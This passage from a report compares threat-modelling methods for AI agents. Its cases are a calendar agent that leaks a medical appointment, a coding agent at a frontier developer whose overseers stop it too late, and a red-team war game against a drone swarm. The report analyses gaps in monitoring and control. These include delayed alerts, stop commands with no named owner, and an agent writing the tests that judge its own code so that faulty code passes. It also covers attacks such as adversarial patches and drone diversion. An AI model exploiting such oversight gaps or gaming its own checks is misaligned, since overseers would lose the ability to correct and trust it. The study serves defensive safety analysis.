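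The demonstration also doesn't show how much the layers contribute. Leath and Huang say that several findings went from medium or informational to high-impact once they saw the part each played in the agent's decisions. However, they compare TITO with ordinary scanners, not with a version that traces the same flows without layer labels. Their article also puts tool execution in layer 3 in one passage and layer 4 in another, and the chain is equally clear with either label.

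Teams keep changing their agents, which gives automation a practical advantage over a diagram drawn by hand. TITO can run on every proposed code change and report only the threats that the change introduces. Reporting only new threats matters because Leath and Huang scanned dozens of codebases and found critical problems in every agent with tools. A rule that blocked all code with a critical finding would stop work on all of those agents. Even so, TITO produced 204 recommendations for one moderately complex agent, and somebody would have to sort through them.

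### The case for keeping layers

One reason for layers is that they give people a shared vocabulary. In a companion paper also called *AI Agents* (2026), the Alliance argues that without agreed terms, practitioners are confused, governance is inconsistent and security has gaps. The paper therefore defines fourteen agent capabilities and eleven agent types, each with a security profile. A reference architecture likewise names the parts of a system, so that the people who run the databases and those who audit them can use the same terms.

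That vocabulary is not yet consistent. In the trust framework, a Level 2 agent needs approval for every action. In ORCHIDEAS, which has levels from 0 to 5, a Level 2 agent acts on its own within a defined scope. A manager who approved "Level 2" for an agent that makes payments could give it a very different degree of autonomy from the one they intended. This may be partly because the trust framework began outside the Alliance. Josh Woodruff of MassiveScale.AI later agreed to transfer it to the CSAI Foundation, which the Alliance had set up. The layer labels also vary. Huang puts approval fatigue in layers 6 and 7, while the MAESTRO playbook puts the overloaded reviewer in layer 5.

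The link to lists of controls is a stronger argument. The reference architecture connects its layers to OWASP's Top 10, NIST's work on agent standards, and the Alliance's own AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of safeguards. A team that finds a threat can look up safeguards that auditors already recognise. STPA produces more specific requirements, such as the one that ties each expense payment to a completed duplicate check, but someone then has to work out which entry in an auditor's list each requirement satisfies.

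A company could use such a list to record some of what the layers leave out. Next to "kill switch", it could write who operates the switch, what information would prompt them to use it, how soon they would receive that information, and when stopping the agent would be dangerous. For example, if the expense agent were stopped after making a payment but before recording it, it might pay the same claim again after a restart.

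## A calendar agent that leaks data without an attacker

The expense agent paid a taxi fare twice when a check returned its answer too late. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that does harm even though all its tools respond on time and work as designed. The agent resolves scheduling conflicts whenever someone edits a calendar. It has three tools: one lists all events with their details, one changes an event, and one sends email.

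In the paper's example, a user adds an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease, from 12 to 1 the next day. The agent sees that it clashes with a work meeting with Bob and asks whether to move the meeting to 3. The user agrees. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to the people affected. The user approved the new meeting time but was not asked about the wording of the email.

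*Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "mosaic actions" for innocuous steps that add up to a violation. Attackers can split a forbidden request into such steps, but the calendar agent combined its steps without an attacker's help.

The calendar agent is an illustration, but real agents also leak data this way. In *AgentCIScope*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 12 agents 936 office tasks with invented data and no attacker. In a single run, the agent that leaked least passed protected information to the wrong person in 32.5% of tasks, and the one that leaked most did so in 94.4%. Of the 11 applications tested, the calendar leaked the most on average. These rates overstate the everyday risk, because Guo and colleagues worded the tasks to encourage oversharing and kept only those on which another agent had already leaked. The agents also protected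 medical details better than travel bookings or personal preferences, so a clinic appointment may be less likely to leak than many other calendar entries.

### From losses to specifications

Doshi and colleagues adapt STPA to find such problems before anyone builds the agent. They list the people the agent affects, including those who never use it, and ask what each of them values. They count the violation of any of these values as a loss, then look for behaviour that could cause it and write requirements to prevent that behaviour.

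| | The user | Other people at the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Privacy | Timely communication |
| Loss | Private information leaks | News of a change arrives late |
| Requirement | Notification emails contain only essential details, and no private information unless the user authorises it | The agent promptly tells all other attendees about every change |
| Specification | An event's details are private to anyone not attending it, and no email may contain data private to its recipient | One email to every attendee directly follows each change to an event |

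The second column matters because an analyst who considered only the user's privacy could have banned email, and Bob would then have arrived at 12 to find nobody there.

The last step replaces words a model has to interpret with conditions a program can check. "Private information" is open to interpretation, but a calendar records who is attending each event. Bob is attending the work meeting but not the appointment, so the email to him may include the meeting's title and new time but nothing from the appointment's entry. This is an information-flow rule, which limits where data may go. The specification about notifying attendees is a temporal rule, which fixes the order of tool calls.

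The privacy specification also covers derived information, which must be at least as private as its source. This stops the agent from rewording the appointment as "a visit to the clinic" and sending that. But the agent chose 3 o'clock because of the appointment, so on a strict reading the new time is also derived from private data. The agent then could not tell Bob when to come, although the other specification requires it to. The privacy specification lets users confirm privacy labels, which could resolve the conflict. A developer could also decide in advance that the time of a meeting belongs to that meeting, whatever the reason for the change.

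### Four kinds of rule

To enforce the specifications, Doshi and colleagues propose four kinds of rule. Software outside the agent would intercept every tool call and apply them.

| Rule | Effect | Example for the calendar agent |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Refuses a flow | Private data may not go into an email |
| Mustlist | Requires a flow | After a change, the agent emails each attendee once |
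| Allowlist | Permits a flow without asking the user | The first email to each attendee after a change |
| Confirmation | Asks the user first | An email that would include private information |

A "flow" here can be a movement of data or a sequence of calls. The aim is to ask the user only when the answer could prevent a loss.

Rules can also conflict. Doshi and colleagues' most conservative policy blocks all email once the agent has listed the user's events. But the agent has to list events to find a clash, and the mustlist requires an email after the change. With both rules in force, the agent could move Bob's meeting and then be unable to tell him. Their more flexible option is to hide unrelated events from the model before it writes the email. Developers who accept some risk could instead allow emails that follow an approved template, which need not include a space for explaining the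 change.

A simpler remedy is to give the agent less information. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on 1,182 benchmark cases and found that they widely fetched sensitive data their tasks did not require. The calendar agent cannot avoid this, because its listing tool returns every detail of every event. A tool that returned only busy times would be enough to find a free slot. The software would also have to remove the title from the notice the agent receives about the new appointment.

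### Labels for tools and data

A program can block private data only if it can identify which data is private. Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for describing and calling tools. The standard's official blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), lists four optional hints that a tool can carry: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it interacts with the outside world. The email tool could therefore carry a hint that it reaches outsiders, but no hint marks the calendar's contents as private. Agents' software must also treat the hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

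Doshi and colleagues would require each server to label its tools, stating at least what a tool can do, how confidential its data is, and whether its output is verified. A label could also be "unsure", which would trigger a question to the user. A proposal from GitHub and OpenAI for trust and sensitivity labels was still a draft in March 2026.

According to the blog, a tool's risk depends on the other tools in the session. It cites the "lethal trifecta", Simon Willison's name for a combination that lets attackers steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. One proposed rule would block any run that combines all three. The calendar agent leaked data with only two, since the user had typed in the appointment and no hostile text was involved. A rule designed to stop theft can therefore miss accidental leaks.

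Labels also have to account for the recipient. If the appointment is simply tagged "private", the agent can't email the clinic to change it. The specification avoids this by defining privacy in terms of attendance, but somebody has to make sure the clinic is on the attendee list. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (November 2026) describes another system for controlling what data tools receive, and it still names writing labels and clearances as the main burden of its policies.

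### What the Alloy check established

Doshi and colleagues tested their design in Alloy, a tool that searches every case up to a set size for one that breaks a rule. They described the agent's steps, tools and messages in formal logic and labeled each message for confidentiality and integrity. They defined a leak as private data reaching a tool not authorized to receive it, and used Alloy to search for a sequence of steps in which that happens.

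Alloy quickly found counterexamples without the rules, including one in which private data reached an external email. It found none once the rules and confirmation steps were in force. Safe sequences were still possible, such as creating an event, rescheduling it and emailing the participants without private details. This matters because a policy that forbade everything would also prevent leaks.

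The guarantee holds only for the description, and only up to the size that Alloy searched. The description contains no language model and assumes every label is correct. In a running agent, the model would read the appointment and compose new sentences, and software would have to work out which of them came from private data. The program to intercept tool calls was still only planned.

Hong, She and colleagues (2026) did enforce rules on running agents in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, which shares three authors with the calendar paper. They used tasks for an airline's customer service, an in-car assistant and a medical records assistant. Without enforcement, agents using GPT-5 broke at least one enforceable rule in 20% to 23% of ordinary tasks, although their instructions included the rules. With enforcement, they could not break these rules because the software refused every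 call that would have done so. They also completed slightly more tasks, perhaps because a refusal came with an explanation and they could try again, though the gain was too small to be statistically significant for the airline.

These results only partly support the calendar design. The researchers judged 93 of 126 requirements enforceable by ordinary code, but only five of those 93 needed information-flow or temporal rules, the two kinds the calendar agent relies on. Most of the others needed a simple check, such as whether a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. The appointment leak is harder to prevent because emailing Bob is correct and only some of what the email might contain is wrong.

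### Where the leak would appear in MAESTRO

Doshi and colleagues did not use MAESTRO, but the leak clearly fits data leakage, one of the framework's cross-layer threats. Huang's definition of that threat doesn't require an attacker. The appointment is in the calendar, which belongs to layer 2, and it leaves through an email tool, which an analyst could put in layer 3 or 7.

Most of the related entries involve an attacker. Data exfiltration in layer 2 means theft, and tool misuse in layer 7 means that someone has manipulated the agent. Leakage through observability can result from a misconfiguration, but it concerns logs and dashboards. An analyst using these entries would probably look for ways an outsider could reach the calendar, but Bob is a colleague, and the agent was supposed to email him.

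Goal misalignment fits this case less well. MAESTRO's cross-layer entry describes a misaligned goal that spreads from one agent to others. Here there is only one agent, and it cleared the clash and told people, as the user wanted. Its goal arguably should have included privacy, but the entry gives poisoned data as an example of a cause, so an analyst using it would look for tampering.

The data leakage entry could still lead a careful analyst to the problem. In MAESTRO's third step, the analyst examines how layers interact, and with only three tools, the calendar is easy to connect with the email. Huang also considers LINDDUN, an older method for privacy threats that is essential for privacy concerns in agents and includes disclosure of information among its categories. But the analyst must still work out the particular sequence, in which the agent lists all events, moves one, and then writes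 to someone who may know about only some of them. The analyst must also notice that a legitimate recipient can be the wrong one for part of a message. Doshi and colleagues reached that point by asking what the user would mind losing.

### Losses without a control structure

Doshi and colleagues use a much simpler version of STPA, without drawing a control structure or going through the four types of unsafe control action (UCA). Their case is therefore direct evidence for starting from losses, but much weaker evidence about the value of the control structure diagram.

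The next table is an original attempt at the missing step. It covers the agent's two commands that change something.

| Command | Missing | Given | Too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send email | Attendees do not hear about a change | The email contains details private to its recipient | The email announces a new time before the calendar has accepted it | The agent tells only some of the attendees |
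| Change event | The clash remains | The agent moves a meeting that matters more than the new event | The agent moves a meeting after people have set off for it | None, because a change is a single step |

The two specifications cover three of these seven UCAs, all about email. Doshi and colleagues mention the risk of moving important meetings, but neither specification prevents it. They offer the two specifications as examples, and a longer list of losses would probably have led to a rule about important meetings.

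The mistimed email is easier to overlook. Suppose the calendar service rejects the change because someone else is editing the meeting. The specification requires an email after every call to change an event, whether or not the call succeeded, so the agent tells Bob to come at 3 while the calendar still shows 12. An analyst drawing the control structure would add an arrow for the calendar's reply and ask what happens when that reply is a rejection.

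The diagram would also show a missing path. Doshi and colleagues say that such an agent could negotiate by email, but none of its three tools reads email, so it would never find out if Bob replied that he couldn't make 3 o'clock.

The control structure is less helpful for finding the leak itself. It would show event details reaching the agent as feedback and an email going out as a command, but it would not show the model copying the details into the email. An analyst would find the leak by asking when sending an email could be hazardous, and only if the list of losses already included privacy. Finding the expense agent's exposure of confidential records depended on the list of losses in the same way.

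An earlier paper by two of the same researchers, *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025), did both parts of the analysis for an application that recommends hiking trails. With a language model's help, the researchers listed 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50. One hazard was that operators had no central dashboard for monitoring performance, so the researchers added one with automatic alerts to the design. They then drew a control structure and looked for unsafe control actions, and found that nothing in the design ensured that anyone would check the dashboard regularly or keep reading its alerts.

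They also give a practical reason for beginning with losses. The existing trail application, like many new agents, had few controls beyond its written instructions, so a diagram would have shown little.

### Narrow agents and general assistants

Doshi and colleagues deliberately chose a narrow agent, arguing that general-purpose agents are hard to secure because their wide scope makes it difficult to state precise safety requirements. Hong, She and colleagues found the same pattern in a review of 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents included checkable rules for the agent as a whole, while five of the 25 for specialised agents did. A narrow scope evidently makes such rules possible, but most benchmarks for specialised agents still lacked them.

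The calendar's narrow scope allows a single rule about attendance to determine who may see what, because it contains only events, and every event has a list of attendees. A general assistant also reads letters, chats and spreadsheets, which have no such list. In one of Guo and colleagues' tasks, a recruiter's agent has to update a manager on job candidates. The agent may tell the manager that a candidate has strong references, but not that the candidate disclosed a minor criminal record, and it finds both while preparing the update. People don't always agree on what should be private. A human reviewer checked 157 items labelled private in the benchmark and agreed on 94.3% of them. The doubtful cases included whether hotel staff should know a guest's preferences, since this might improve the service.

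## A coding agent that is stopped too late

Unlike the calendar agent, which has only three tools, a coding agent can write programs, run commands on a company's computers and change the tests that its own programs have to pass. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analysed such an agent working inside a developer of frontier (the most capable) AI models. They applied STPA and two related methods, one for finding gaps in an organisation's published plans and one for finding small changes that accumulate.

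The company is a generic one that Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed from developers' safety frameworks and risk reports, research on controlling AI, and laws already in force. They had no data from inside any company. They gave the generic company reasonable precautions: automated monitoring, human review of code before it joins the shared codebase, restricted environments for at least some agents, and ways for staff to report worrying behaviour. Then they looked for ways people could still lose control, which they define as no longer being able to reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes soon enough to prevent serious harm. A company can therefore have all of these powers and still lose control by using them too late.

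### Three controllers and one codebase

The control structure has three controllers, with the company's codebase at the bottom as the controlled process.

| Controller | Commands |
|---|---|
| Safety and security oversight | Stop an instance of the agent; replace its output with a trusted model's |
| Software engineer | Stop an instance; give instructions by chat; change the agent's permissions |
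| Coding agent | Write code; run shell commands |

Carlucci and colleagues checked the seven commands against the four types of unsafe control action (UCA) and listed 22 UCAs. None belongs to the type "stopped too soon or applied too long". A permission that outlasts its task would fit this type, but they recorded it as a missing command, which is equally valid.

They also listed six losses and focused on two, the loss of proprietary information and the loss of human control over the codebase or infrastructure. Three of their eight hazards matter most here. The company's safeguards may not match what the model can do, the agent may act faster than its overseers can detect and intervene, or it may have influenced the tests and monitoring tools people use to judge it.

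### Two delays before the stop command

Carlucci and colleagues work through a UCA in which the oversight team stops an instance after it has produced dangerous or harmful output, though the same command would have been correct earlier. They give two causes. One is procedural delay, in which the team knows it should stop the agent but has to follow a decision process that takes too long. The other is delayed feedback, in which the warning exists but sits in a queue or gets lost on its way to the team.

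The two delays add up. In a hypothetical example, an agent starts a three-hour task at 9.00, and at 9.40 it changes a setting that opens confidential records to every employee. The company's monitoring examines each session after it ends, so it raises the alert after 12.00, and a member of the oversight team reads it at 12.30. Two managers have to approve a stop, and the second is in a meeting until 14.30.

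The stop command comes 4 hours and 50 minutes after the harm began. Feedback took 2 hours and 50 minutes, and the decision took two hours. If the team could act without approval, it would stop the agent at 12.30, half an hour after the task had finished. If the alert were instant but approval still took two hours, the command would come at 11.40 and prevent only the last 20 minutes of work. Nothing in the example is broken, since the monitoring found the problem, the managers made the right decision, and the stop command works.

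The order of events is realistic, although the times are not. According to Carlucci and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI both describe monitoring sessions after they end. Where a developer gives a time for human review, it is about 30 minutes, while some tasks last for hours or a whole day. A stop command based on such monitoring cannot limit the harm from the session that triggered it, so the company needs a control that acts sooner. The generic company described in the paper has software that blocks individual high-risk actions by its most autonomous agents.

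The paper's appendix gives two more possible causes of the late stop. The team may miss the warning among routine messages, or other automated systems may have already picked up the harmful code. In the second case, the team has to reverse the change as well as stop the agent.

Stopping the agent sooner has its own risks. An agent halted partway through replacing a database might have deleted the old one but not yet created the new one. A false alarm can also make staff slower to issue or obey the next stop. Both the engineer and the oversight team can stop an instance, so each may assume the other is dealing with it.

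One of the paper's constraints avoids much of this. If the agent outpaces its overseers, the system must slow it down or hold back its output until they catch up. Holding the code from the morning's session until 12.30 would have delayed the engineer by half an hour, and nobody would have had to make a decision. It would not have prevented the change at 9.40, which took effect immediately, so the company would have to hold back some commands as well as code.

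This constraint is not easy to find in the analysis by starting from the late stop. The UCA table links the late stop to excessive permissions, unverified output and mismatched safeguards, but not to the hazard that best describes it, an agent that outpaces its overseers. An analyst who started from that hazard and looked for the commands involved would find two of the agent's commands but neither of the stop commands.

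For the fourth step of STPA, Carlucci and colleagues had a language model generate about 250 loss scenarios, which they checked. They had a second instance of the model sort the scenarios into the 35 general types in their table. At least one link in that table looks wrong, because it traces a vulnerability caused by the agent's output to an unsafe control action in which the agent writes no code. Such errors are a risk when a language model does much of the drafting. Carlucci and colleagues describe the scenarios as candidates and warn that the model's help may have skewed which ones they considered.

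They also decline to rank anything. A company deciding whether to speed up its alerts or its approvals would need its own records of how long each takes. They argue that without such records, a ranking would look more precise than it is.

### Rules without an owner

Approval may be slow because it is unclear who can give it. Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) is a method for finding such uncertainty before a system is designed in detail. The analyst starts with a description of how an organisation intends to operate, lists every controller, its commands, what it controls and what feedback it receives, and treats any missing entry as a finding.

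AI developers do not publish a description of this kind, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one for their generic company. In the first pass, they used only company documents and enacted law, and did not fill the gaps. In the second, they compared the resulting requirements with research, investigative reporting and whistleblowers' accounts, and judged each requirement to be evidenced, violated or unknown. An auditor could ask a company to disclose whatever is marked "unknown".

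The model has 15 controllers and 21 control relationships, and the first pass produced about 50 findings. Public documents describe monitoring and code review in some detail but are much thinner on who sets the rules. Four tasks have no named controller:

- keeping the agent's access policy up to date;
- assessing catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models;
- pausing or restricting a model, or switching to another, when confidence in it falls;
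- reporting safety incidents to the regulator.

California's SB 53, a law on transparency in frontier AI, requires the risk assessments and the incident reports. A company has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent. The missing authority to pause a model can delay the stop, because the team first has to find out who can take the model out of service.

Other rules have an enforcer, but nobody is named as responsible for setting them. The documents describe access controls, lists of permitted commands, automated security tests and sandboxes (restricted environments in which an agent runs), but not who decides which commands go on the list or when a sandbox should become stricter. Human reviewers examine each code change separately, so nobody is clearly responsible for noticing the combined effect of a year's exceptions.

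The STPA analysis missed this because none of its seven commands sets a rule. Adding a command for the oversight team, like the finance manager's "change policy", would have led to the question of what happens when nobody updates the sandbox after a model upgrade.

Carlucci and colleagues also found that the company's safety officer can authorise temporary deployment of a model before its audit is complete, but nobody has a matching power to cut deployment back. However, their table gives the same officer decisions on scaling, which include restricting the scope of deployment. The gap therefore seems limited to models already in use, where the power to pause exists but nobody is named as holding it.

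These are gaps in public documents. A company may well have an internal list of owners, and Carlucci and colleagues do not claim otherwise. The law creates a duty for two of the tasks, so an outsider could reasonably expect to be able to check who performs them.

### Small changes that add up

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is for studying harm that develops while everyone does their job acceptably. The analyst describes the work as a set of activities, called functions, and links two functions when one uses the other's output as an input, resource, rule, precondition or time limit. The analyst then considers what would happen if several functions were performed at the poor end of acceptable at the same time.

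Carlucci and colleagues used six functions: developing software with the agent, generating code, integrating it, monitoring the agent, providing infrastructure, and setting policy. They found four patterns.

| Pattern | How it develops |
|---|---|
| Controls drift together | Staff grant exceptions, remove alerts that never caught anything, and keep the same review rules while the number of code changes grows |
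| New model, old monitoring | The company upgrades the agent overnight but has tuned its monitoring to the previous model |
| Saturated codebase | The agent's code and tests become the standard for judging its later code |
| Anchored review | The reviewer reads the agent's explanation along with the code and confirms what the agent meant to do without judging the code independently |

Drift is dangerous because one function sets the rules for all the others. Suppose code review and monitoring each miss 10% of problems, independently of each other, so that together they miss 1%. If the same pressure to work faster raises both rates to 30%, together they miss 9%, so tripling each control's miss rate lets nine times as many problems through.

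The saturated codebase creates a loop in which the agent writes code, an engineer submits it, reviewers integrate it, and the agent reads the enlarged codebase as context for its next task. An agent that tends to omit checks for expired logins might build an internal service that accepts them, and write tests that pass because they never try one. It then uses that service as a model for the next. A reviewer who compares the two finds them consistent, and by the fifth service the omission looks like the company's normal practice.

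The agent's share of the tests can grow quickly. Suppose a codebase starts with 10,000 tests written by people and gains 1,000 a month, 900 of them written by the agent. After a year, the agent has written 10,800 of the 22,000 tests, or 49%. A monthly report on new code would show nothing unusual, because the agent's share of new tests is the same every month.

Nobody has shown that this happens. FRAM is meant for analysts who observe how people actually work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only documents about how work is supposed to go. They also had to set aside the method's assumption that technology behaves steadily, because a language model's output varies as much as a person's. They discarded two patterns from an early draft. One, about data leaking as a side effect, was unrealistic under the assumed safeguards, and the other turned out to be ordinary software maintenance. None of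 the four remaining patterns requires an agent that is trying to evade its overseers, and FRAM does not cover agents that are.

A company could check for most of them with figures it probably has or could collect: the time from alert to intervention, the number of code changes per reviewer, the quality of a sample of reviews, and the number and age of exceptions. Carlucci and colleagues recommend publishing only aggregates and giving the full figures to an auditor in confidence, because the details could help an attacker.

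### Why the control structure did not show the loop

In the earlier cases, the main argument for control structures was that they make an analyst draw feedback paths. The saturated codebase is a feedback path, but the STPA diagram did not reveal it.

The first step of STPA, which comes before any diagram, already lists the hazard of an agent influencing its own evaluation. But the UCA table links that hazard to only one command, in which the agent writes code with vulnerabilities, backdoors or other harmful content. This covers the service that accepts expired logins but not the tests that fail to check for that problem, because the tests contain nothing harmful.

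The diagram shows the codebase as a single box, which contains the product code, the tests, the documentation and the earlier examples that reviewers compare against. The agent's code and the tests that check it are both inside that box, so the diagram has no arrow from one to the other. Carlucci and colleagues chose this level of detail to keep the diagram readable.

A more detailed diagram would not necessarily have revealed the loop. Their STECA model is much more detailed, with separate entries for the human code reviewer, an AI reviewer and the automated security tests, and the loop is missing there too. The model shows the coding agent only as something that others control, so nothing connects it to the codebase. FRAM revealed the loop with just six functions because a FRAM analyst has to connect any output to whatever uses it. Arrows in a control structure show commands and the feedback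 on them, and few people would think of a test file as a source of commands.

Even the FRAM model does not show the whole problem. Its links carry the codebase back to the agent, but the function that integrates new code takes its rules only from the policy function and the monitoring. The harmful part, in which old tests set the standard for new code, appears only in the explanation. Carlucci and colleagues must have supplied it from their knowledge of how software teams work.

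The control structure needed a separate box for the tests. The next table is an original sketch of that version.

| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Change the product code; change the tests | Test results; existing code |
| Test suite | Pass or block a code change | The code change |
| Human reviewer | Approve or reject a code change | Test results; the agent's explanation; similar code already in use |

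The agent now controls the tests that control its own code. This resembles the flaw in the expense system, where the agent saved its notes in the same store it read policy from. The four questions now also apply to the command "change the tests". The agent might change a test so that faulty code passes, or add a service without adding a test for expired logins.

The sketch would still not show how slowly the problem grows. The context of a UCA could be that the agent has already written most of the tests for a service, but nothing in the four types prompts an analyst to think of it. Gradual change is easier to include in the fourth step, where one of the listed loss scenarios is that repeated harmless alarms teach a controller to ignore real ones. An analyst could write a similar scenario about a reviewer who gets used to the agent's habits. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA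 Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems*, also treat gradual degradation as a route to loss of control, but they acknowledge that their framework does not yet fully address AI systems that modify their own training or architecture. A coding agent that rewrites its own tests is a milder case of the same difficulty.

So a control structure shows the feedback between boxes but not what happens inside each one. To compensate, analysts can list what the agent can write in each box and check whether anyone uses any of it to judge the agent. In the codebase, this check would have identified the tests.

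Under the paper's constraint for this hazard, people must set and maintain evaluation criteria independently of the system they are evaluating. Applying this to all 900 of the agent's new tests each month would remove much of the benefit of having the agent. A company could instead run a small set of security tests on every code change and allow only people to edit those tests. A single test that tries an expired login on each new service would have caught the fault in the first service.

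### The same findings on MAESTRO's layers

Carlucci and colleagues did not use MAESTRO, so the mapping in the table below is this report's own. It places their findings on MAESTRO's seven 2025 layers and compares the findings with the six threats Huang lists for layer 5, evaluation and observability.

| Finding | Likely layer | Nearest threat listed in layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow decision to stop the agent | 5 or 6 | None |
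| Delayed feedback to the oversight team | 5 | Denial of service on evaluation infrastructure |
| Rules with no named owner | 6 | None |
| No named authority to cut back deployment | 6 | None |
| Controls that drift together | 3, 4, 5 and 6 | None |
| New model, old monitoring | 1 and 5 | Evasion of detection |
| Agent-written tests as the standard | 2, 3 or 5 | Manipulation of evaluation metrics |
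| Reviewer anchored by the agent's explanation | 5 | None |

Six of the eight findings could belong in layer 5, and three of them come close to matching a threat listed there. All three listed threats are deliberate acts: someone disrupts the tests, an agent is built to avoid alerts, or an adversary biases a benchmark to favour its own agent. The coding agent's tests, however, became biased without anyone intending it. The layer's description covers how people evaluate and monitor agents, which is broad enough for all six findings, but its list of threats steers the analyst towards attackers.

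The open MAESTRO playbook comes closer. Its questions for layer 5 include whether there are alerts for drift in behaviour. Such alerts could catch a change in an agent's habits, but not controls that loosen while those habits stay the same. MAESTRO's *Threat Taxonomy* includes over-reliance on AI output, which fits the anchored reviewer, and a flood of log entries that buries real warnings, which would delay feedback. Another entry, about timing, covers permissions that change between when software checks them and when it uses them. This would have helped with the withdrawn coffee mandate, but it does not cover a stop command that comes too late.

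A closer comparison is MAESTRO's *Worked Example*, which models three agents that review code, set up servers and deploy software. None of its eight main threats is a late stop or a late reversal. One proposed safeguard would automatically undo certain deployments if the software fails its health checks within 15 minutes. However, a service that accepts expired logins would still pass those checks.

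The same example does contain a case much like the saturated codebase. An agent invents a firewall rule that leaves a port open. The rule goes into the file that specifies how the servers should be configured, so later deployments preserve it, and weeks later an attacker finds the port. The analyst found this case by tracing one mistake from layer to layer. A proposed safeguard compares the servers with an approved baseline, but the rule was part of an approved plan, so the comparison might not reveal the problem.

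Automatic scanning has a similar weakness. Leath and Huang call the drift of threat models away from the code "the real enemy". But when their scanner, TITO, reports only the threats that a change introduces, it omits any threat already in the code. A team worried about accumulation would also have to run the full scan from time to time.

In *Coding Agent Security*, Huang, the creator of MAESTRO, locates the danger in the links between layers, a "column of arrows you cannot see". Huang traces a coding agent's risk from untrusted text through the model's interpretation to an action and then a commit or deployment. The sequence ends there, so to get the loop, an analyst has to add an arrow from the committed code back to the text that the agent reads next.

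Layers help more with the missing owners. A company could record, layer by layer, who decides which data the agent may read, which tools it may call, how strict its sandbox is and when an alert should go off. That record would fit naturally in the governance and accountability domain of the Cloud Security Alliance's ten-layer architecture.

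## A drone-swarm war game

*Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes an exercise at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute in which a blue team defended a design for a swarm of surveillance drones while a red team planned attacks on it. Both teams used STPA-Sec, the form of STPA that includes attacks. The blue team therefore had an opponent who could show them what they had missed, which Carlucci and colleagues lacked when they analysed their coding agent.

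### One operator and many drones

The drones watch the perimeter of a military base. An AI agent lets one person supervise all of them.

| Controller | Commands going down | Feedback coming up |
|---|---|---|
| Human operator | State the intent of the mission | System status; alerts |
| Agent | Mission commands | Position and status; detections |
| Flight control system | Movement commands | Position and status |

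A computer vision model produces the detections from the drones' sensor data. The diagram also includes a tool server, which the agent presumably uses to reach the other components.

The operator depends heavily on the alerts. If none arrive, the operator cannot tell whether the night is quiet or the system has missed an intruder. A status message that every drone is healthy would look the same in both cases.

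### How the two teams worked

The blue team could work from its own control structure. The red team had incomplete knowledge of the system, so it began with what any such system would have to do. Using Poh's method, a design process based on behaviour, it identified five responsibilities: decide on a mission plan, avoid obstacles and other aircraft, turn the plan into actions, keep the drone stable and on its route, and recognise and remember anything worth reporting. The blue team's design included all five.

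The red team then looked for unsafe control actions (UCAs) and for attacks that could cause them. It prioritised attacks that would work on many possible designs, and noted what reconnaissance each would need. The blue team prioritised defences that would work against many attacks.

Both teams named the same four losses: death or injury, loss of equipment, failure to defend the base, and loss of sensitive information. The blue team put death or injury first and information last, while the red team put information first. Their hazards were also similar, with one exception.

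| Blue team | Red team |
|---|---|
| A drone flies too close to another object in the air | A drone is too close to another aircraft |
| A drone flies too close to terrain | A drone is too close to the ground or an object |
| The system reports hostile activity that is not there, or misses activity that is | A drone cannot accurately collect and report mission data |
| The system sends information over an insecure channel or to someone unauthorised | A drone cannot protect mission data |
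| An adversary captures a drone | A malicious actor gets physical access to a drone |
| Missed | A drone becomes uncontrollable |

Walsh and colleagues say the overlap arose because hazards do not depend on how engineers build the system. By the same reasoning, the blue team needed no extra information to find the last hazard.

This is an odd hazard to miss with a method that treats safety as a control problem. The blue team's other hazards cover some of the danger, since a drone that ignores commands may well hit something. But a drone that stops responding and hovers at a safe distance from everything would not count as a collision risk. A gap in the list of hazards can also lead a team to miss unsafe commands later in the analysis. Several of the red team's attacks interfere with navigation or radio links, and the blue team may have had less reason to look for them.

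### Three attacks on one alert

Walsh and colleagues work through three attacks that aim to cause the same unsafe control action (UCA), in which a drone does not issue an alert when an unidentified individual is present.

| Type of attack | What it exploits | Blue team's defence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguise | The system must not raise alerts about friendly forces | Visual tags that identify friendly forces | Fails |
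| Adversarial patch, a pattern designed to make a vision model err | The vision model | Considered special training for the model and processing of its input | Needs practical testing |
| Diversion | A drone automatically leaves its route to investigate ambiguous signals | None | Succeeds |

Only the patch requires a flaw in the vision model. The diversion can work even when every component behaves as designed. A defender could find the diversion without knowing anything about AI, by asking when it would be unsafe to send a drone to investigate. One such case is when no other drone is watching the stretch of perimeter it leaves, so the design could require a second drone to take over that stretch first. The red team also lists a diversion of two drones at once, so the design would need to limit how many can be away at the same time.

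### Who decided what worked

The red team proposed 21 attacks in all.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Was the attack relevant to the system? | 20 yes, 1 no |
| Had the blue team anticipated it? | 10 yes, 11 no |
| Did it succeed? | 3 yes, 7 partly, 11 no |

Walsh and colleagues do not name a judge, define partial success or give the size of either team. The three worked examples suggest that someone compared each attack with the blue team's planned defences on paper. For the patch, they concluded that only practical red teaming could determine the outcome. But the counts for the three success categories add up to 21, so they must have put the patch in one of them.

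The numbers are therefore judgements about a design, and 10 successes or partial successes out of 21 is not the rate at which attacks would work in the field. The figure for relevance is more informative, because all but one of the red team's attacks applied to the system even though the team did not know how it was built.

### The eleven attacks that the defenders missed

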